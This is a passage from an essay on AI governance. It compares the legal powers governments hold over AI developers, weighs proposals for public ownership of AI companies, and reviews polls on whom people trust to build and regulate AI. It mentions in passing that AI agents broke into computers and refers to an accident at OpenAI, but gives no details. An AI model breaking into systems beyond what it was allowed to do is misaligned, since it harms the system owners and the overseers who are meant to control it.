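Even a large company would find that hard to ignore. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine. An elected parliament and the member governments passed the Act and can amend it. So an executive body has gained control over models here too, but it acts under a detailed statute and the courts can review its actions.

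The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it restrains companies more than it does European armies and would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Companies can't withdraw from this requirement as they can from the White House accord. An audit doesn't stop a dangerous release by itself, but it gives officials and courts findings they can act on. Only Illinois voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law, even though a national company may apply the same audit everywhere.

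| Form of control | Who decides | What they can compel | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Secretary of war | Contractors must keep a supplier out of military work | Courts, which may defer on security |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A company must restrict access to a model | Courts on narrow grounds, or Congress by changing the law |
| Neutrality order | Agencies that buy AI | Suppliers must accept contract terms | Courts, or a later president |
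| White House accord | The companies | Nothing | The press and public opinion |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's appointees | Nothing by itself | The president |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, tests, safety measures, withdrawal and fines | EU courts, parliament and member governments |
| Illinois's audit law | Illinois | Audits | Courts and Illinois voters |

The strongest American powers in the table belong to officials who answer to the president. Congress passed the laws behind the first two before anyone had built a model like Mythos, and it did not decide how officials should use those laws on AI developers.

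### Should the public own the companies?

Some people think the state should own AI companies as well as regulate them. Proposals in the 2026 debate range from seizing the companies to buying a few shares. This debate differs from the one about designing a new government project because these companies already have owners, customers and contracts.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the AI companies and pay nothing for them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says that a few untrustworthy executives should not control it. He points out that one of Anthropic's senior researchers puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the people building a technology believe that, it is reasonable to ask why they should be the ones to decide whether to continue.

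Some of Ackerman's other evidence is weaker. Anthropic supports a bill that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for emergency powers doesn't make smaller harms legal, just as a law on terrorism doesn't legalise ordinary murder. A fairer criticism would be that the threshold is too high.

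The main difficulty with Ackerman's plan is who would end up in charge. He says that "the people must win", but the law he wants to use, the Defense Production Act, gives power to the president. Hegseth threatened to use the same law to get Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman himself worries about how deeply AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Without a new law that put voters' representatives in charge, seizure would hand AI to the officials he distrusts.

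Courts might also block a government takeover. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. Congress could authorise a purchase at a fair price, but that would be extremely expensive and close to the bailout that Ackerman rejects.

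In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns AI companies, and "soft" forms such as partial stakes and profit-sharing. The people he criticises include Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump officials, who have reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them.

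Thierer argues mainly that people find out which ideas work through competition. He thinks that if the state owned part of an AI company, officials would favor certain firms and methods for political reasons. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

This argument is good for ordinary products but less persuasive for AGI, because faster innovation helps only if developers can keep it safe, and competition may lead them to cut safeguards. His warning about political control is stronger, and Anthropic's experience supports it. But the government pressured Anthropic without owning it, so rejecting public ownership would not be enough to prevent political control. General rules would help only if courts made the president follow them.

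Sanders's proposal would, in principle, give the public more control. With half of the voting shares, a public body could block most decisions that a company's board put to shareholders. The proposal's effect would depend on who cast those votes. A president who appointed the people casting them could dictate a model's politics, whereas an elected board or one appointed by Congress would spread the power more widely.

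Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, takes a middle position. He thinks that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, export controls, government contracts and small stakes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government 5% of the company, and India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. Kalash would allow such stakes, but only with limits:

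- A separate public fund would hold the shares, instead of a ministry that buys or regulates AI.
- The fund would have few votes or none, and no power over what models say.
- The company would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout.
- Profits could pay for things like worker retraining and computing power for universities.

The limits address a real conflict of interest, since a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to regulate it. Suppose that a public fund owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a strict safety order would cut the company's value by a tenth. The order would cost the fund

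0.05 × 0.10 × $1 trillion = $5 billion.

The cost would be $50 billion with the 50% stake that Sanders proposes. A separate fund makes it harder for shareholders' interests to influence regulators, but ministers would still know how much money was at stake. Kalash admits that companies might offer shares as "political insurance".

Kalash's proposal would give citizens some of the profits from AI but little power over it. A fund without votes could not stop a release, protect a whistleblower or refuse a military contract. Kalash leaves those decisions to general laws, independent regulators and courts. That keeps the president from directing a model through the state's shares, but it adds no check on the company beyond what those laws already provide. If the only rules are a voluntary accord, a passive stake would barely change who controls AI.

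## Surveys of whom people trust to build AI

Voters are supposed to be one of the checks on AI developers in a democracy, so it matters whom they would trust to build AI. Pollsters have asked about this since 2018, but most ask about AI in general. Someone who trusts a university to build a tool for reading X-rays might not trust it to build AGI.

### Americans in 2018

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, published the results in 2019. Each person saw five names from a list of 15 possible developers and said how much confidence they had in each "to develop AI in the best interests of the public".

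| Developer | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 12% |
| Technology companies in general | 44% | 12% |
| An international research organisation, such as CERN | 41% | 19% |
| A nonprofit, such as OpenAI | 40% | 23% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 14% |
| Facebook | 19% | 13% |

Americans trusted university researchers most, one point ahead of the military. Roughly 650 people rated each developer, so each figure could be off by about four points, and a one-point lead is too small to show a real difference. The military's score complicates the case for civil developers, although Americans trusted another arm of the state much less than technology companies.

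Companies appear more trusted than nonprofits because more respondents had no opinion about nonprofits. Among respondents who had an opinion about each type of organization, about half trusted it. The survey used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how much people trust nonprofits today.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans how much confidence they had in various organizations to *manage* the development and use of AI. 41% expressed confidence in technology companies, and just over a quarter did in the federal government. The question didn't include universities or the military, so the survey can't show whether Americans trusted universities to oversee AI as well as to build it.

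### AI researchers

A year later, Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues put similar questions to 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape "advanced AI" in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

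Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, higher than any company. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were rated above Facebook and the Chinese companies. Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military and the United Nations. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the UN 1.74, compared with 1.06 from the public.

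Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they may not be neutral, since many of them probably belonged to the scientific bodies they were rating. Only 17% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted answered any of the survey, and they may have cared more about governance than those who didn't respond. The survey also dates from 2019, long before OpenAI's agents broke into computers.

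Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would act on their distrust by resigning, or threatening to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That would be a real check on a developer if they followed through, but saying so in a survey is much easier than doing it.

### Forty-seven countries

The largest study covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Respondents reported how much confidence they had in various entities "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". The table's figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), with advanced economies first and emerging economies second.

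| Entity | Moderate confidence or more | High or very high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% / 88% | 50% / 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% / 80% | 41% / 47% |
| Big technology companies | 64% / 84% | 30% / 55% |
| Commercial organisations, such as banks | 60% / 75% | 23% / 39% |
| National government | 58% / 65% | 26% / 39% |

The middle column gives the headline figures, but "moderate" is a fairly low standard. The last column distinguishes the entities better. On that measure, universities lead big technology companies by 20 points in advanced economies but by only three in emerging economies.

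This survey result is the best evidence that people want universities to play a larger part in AI. But the question covered both developing and using AI, and some respondents probably had in mind a university using a chatbot to teach. Healthcare institutions came second, yet few people would conclude from this that hospitals should train frontier models. The ranking may simply reflect trust in institutions that already teach people's children or treat their illnesses.

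### Democracies and other countries

The study groups countries by wealth, not by political system, so the averages can't show whether democracies differ from other countries, but it also has results for single countries. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government. In the United States, Japan, Italy, Spain and several other democracies, at least half had low confidence. An earlier round had a similar pattern for confidence in governments to *regulate* AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports 86% in China and 70% in India, but 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain.

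Trust is not a good test of who should build AGI. China's government would pass it more easily than America's, but people living under an authoritarian government may not want to tell a pollster that they distrust it. They may also have heard little about its failures, since state media are unlikely to report them. In a democracy, low confidence can be a sign that newspapers and opposition parties are doing their jobs. Democratic governments can also have the public's confidence, as in Norway and India, so the political system only partly explains how much people trust their government.

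Big technology companies also inspire confidence outside the rich democracies. Over 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 46% in New Zealand. The examples given included Tencent and Huawei as well as Google and OpenAI, so people in different countries were probably judging different companies, and likewise different universities. Someone in China who trusts the country's universities is mostly trusting state institutions, so that trust doesn't support the claim that civil developers in democracies are best.

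### Trust in AI companies in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended ten days earlier, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

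Trust in companies is low, but it isn't clear that it has fallen much. The 24% figure is for trust in "leaders of AI companies", so it isn't directly comparable with the 44% who trusted "tech companies" in 2018, when named companies already scored lower than companies in general. Gallup (2026) is a better guide to change because it repeats the same question. It found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above 2023 and 2024.

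Even so, more people are using AI. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year before. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still object to its maker building AGI, just as a person can drive to work and object to how oil companies behave. If a company cited figures like these to say that the public has accepted its product, that wouldn't show that the public supports it building AGI.

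### Government control and public ownership

Americans prefer the government over AI companies to settle disputes about AI safety. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 15% said the companies should, and 35% weren't sure. When asked whom they trusted to decide whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, only 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

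People can want the government to be in charge of AI without trusting the current government. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans also doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately.

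There is less evidence on nationalisation. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random half of the sample that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders and told the rest only that it came from a senator. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

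Those are high numbers for such a radical idea, but this question had no "not sure" option, which more than a third of people had chosen on the question about the final say. The wording also didn't specify who would cast the fund's votes.

*Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) reports a poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership *and operation* of AI than opposed it. Such an arrangement is closer to a government project. However, an advocate of public ownership commissioned the poll, and Democratic voters are probably more sympathetic to the idea than other Americans.

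### Whether anyone should build AGI

Many people would rather nobody built AGI yet. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute. It described "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to most definitions of AGI. Of the respondents, 56% thought developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. For "Superhuman AI" the figure was 64%, including 30% who said never.

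The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and respondents read about the controversy and a list of benefits and risks before answering. Still, other polls had similar results. In September 2023, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

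The share of people who want to stop AI development depends heavily on the choices a poll gives them. Bryson Gillette let people rate each policy separately, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose one of four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. The summer's break-ins should have made people more cautious, so the question format probably explains most of the difference.

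Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and found that people preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to the companies developing it. The 15% of people who knew least about AI's current abilities put the companies first. The better informed also differed from this group in age, income and education, so knowledge of AI may not explain the difference in their answers.

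Americans seem to trust international scientific bodies more than international political ones. In the 2018 survey, 41% trusted an organisation like CERN to develop AI, while 28% trusted bodies such as the UN or the European Union to manage it. A coalition project might therefore win more support if scientists appeared to run it. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), voters were almost evenly divided, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% wanting it to act independently.

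### Developing, using and regulating

Companies and governments change places depending on what the question is about.

| What people judged | Who answered | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence to develop AI | Americans, 2018 | 44% | 30% (civilian) |
| Confidence to manage AI | Americans, 2018 | 41% | About 27% (federal) |
| At least moderate confidence to develop and use AI | Advanced economies, 2024–25 | 64% (big technology companies) | 58% |
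| Should regulate AI | 47 countries, 2024–25 | 65% (industry) | 69% |
| Should have a great deal of responsibility for regulation | American voters, May 2026 | 54% | 51% (federal) |
| Should have the final say on safety | Americans, June 2026 | 15% | 49% |

Respondents rate companies higher on ability to do the work, but they trust the government far more when the two disagree about safety. A person can think that officials are slow and ill-informed and still want them to make the final decision, because otherwise the company would be judging itself.

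Support for different regulators looks more even than it is because most of these surveys let people endorse every option. In the 47-country study, majorities supported five different kinds of regulator, with international law highest at 76%. The word "responsibility" in the Fox News poll is also ambiguous. A voter who thinks the technology industry should bear a great deal of it might mean that companies should write the rules, or that they should fix the problems they cause.

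### What trust can justify

Zhang (2021) argues in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the public has a major stake in AI, so it should have a voice in policy. Surveys help provide that voice. If most people distrust a developer, even its good decisions will be harder to accept as legitimate. Three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, which is a serious problem for the argument that those companies should keep leading because they answer to the public.

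Even a university that came first in every poll would still need someone to authorise it to build AGI, because answering a poll isn't the same as giving consent. Consent requires some understanding of the choice and a way to refuse, and most people have neither. In the 47-country study, 83% didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 78% of 1,000 adults felt they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI.

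Trust is even weaker evidence of competence. None of the respondents had inspected a university's computer security or watched it contain a dangerous model. Universities had hardly any frontier models to contain, so their good reputation comes from other work. If a university built AGI and had an accident like OpenAI's, it might lose its lead in trust over the companies within a month. Misplaced trust can also do harm, because people are less likely to check an institution they already trust.

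### Trusted inspectors

People trust universities most, but universities can't afford to build frontier models. Having them evaluate companies' models seems more promising than giving them enough money and chips to compete. Evaluation needs far less computing power, and some academics already do it. Competing would expose universities to the pressures that may have reduced public trust in companies, such as secrecy, large investors or military customers.

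Polls offer some support for having academics review AI systems. University researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety in Bryson Gillette's survey, although one in five people trusted nobody. Verasight found that 89% of Americans wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release, and 86% in the September Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Neither of these two polls described the reviewers as academics, so connecting their results to trust in university researchers requires a small inference.

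Outside review may also reassure people less than its popularity suggests. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked which of eight measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%, behind measures such as human oversight and a right to keep one's data out of the system. Perhaps people doubt that a third party would be independent.

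People would sometimes be right to distrust university inspectors. Many AI academics take money from the companies, hope to work for them or depend on them for access. A company could also use a university's reputation to make a weak safety review look respectable. University inspectors would need secure funding from elsewhere, enough access to find problems and the right to publish them. Even then, some people might not believe the findings, since trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind varies by party, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026).

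Pollsters could test the idea fairly cheaply. They could show people a safety report on an imaginary model, tell random groups that it came from the developer, a government agency, a university, or a university that the developer had paid, and then ask whether the company should release the model. In every group, half should read the same favourable report and half the same damning one, because an inspector is of little use if people believe it only when the news is good.
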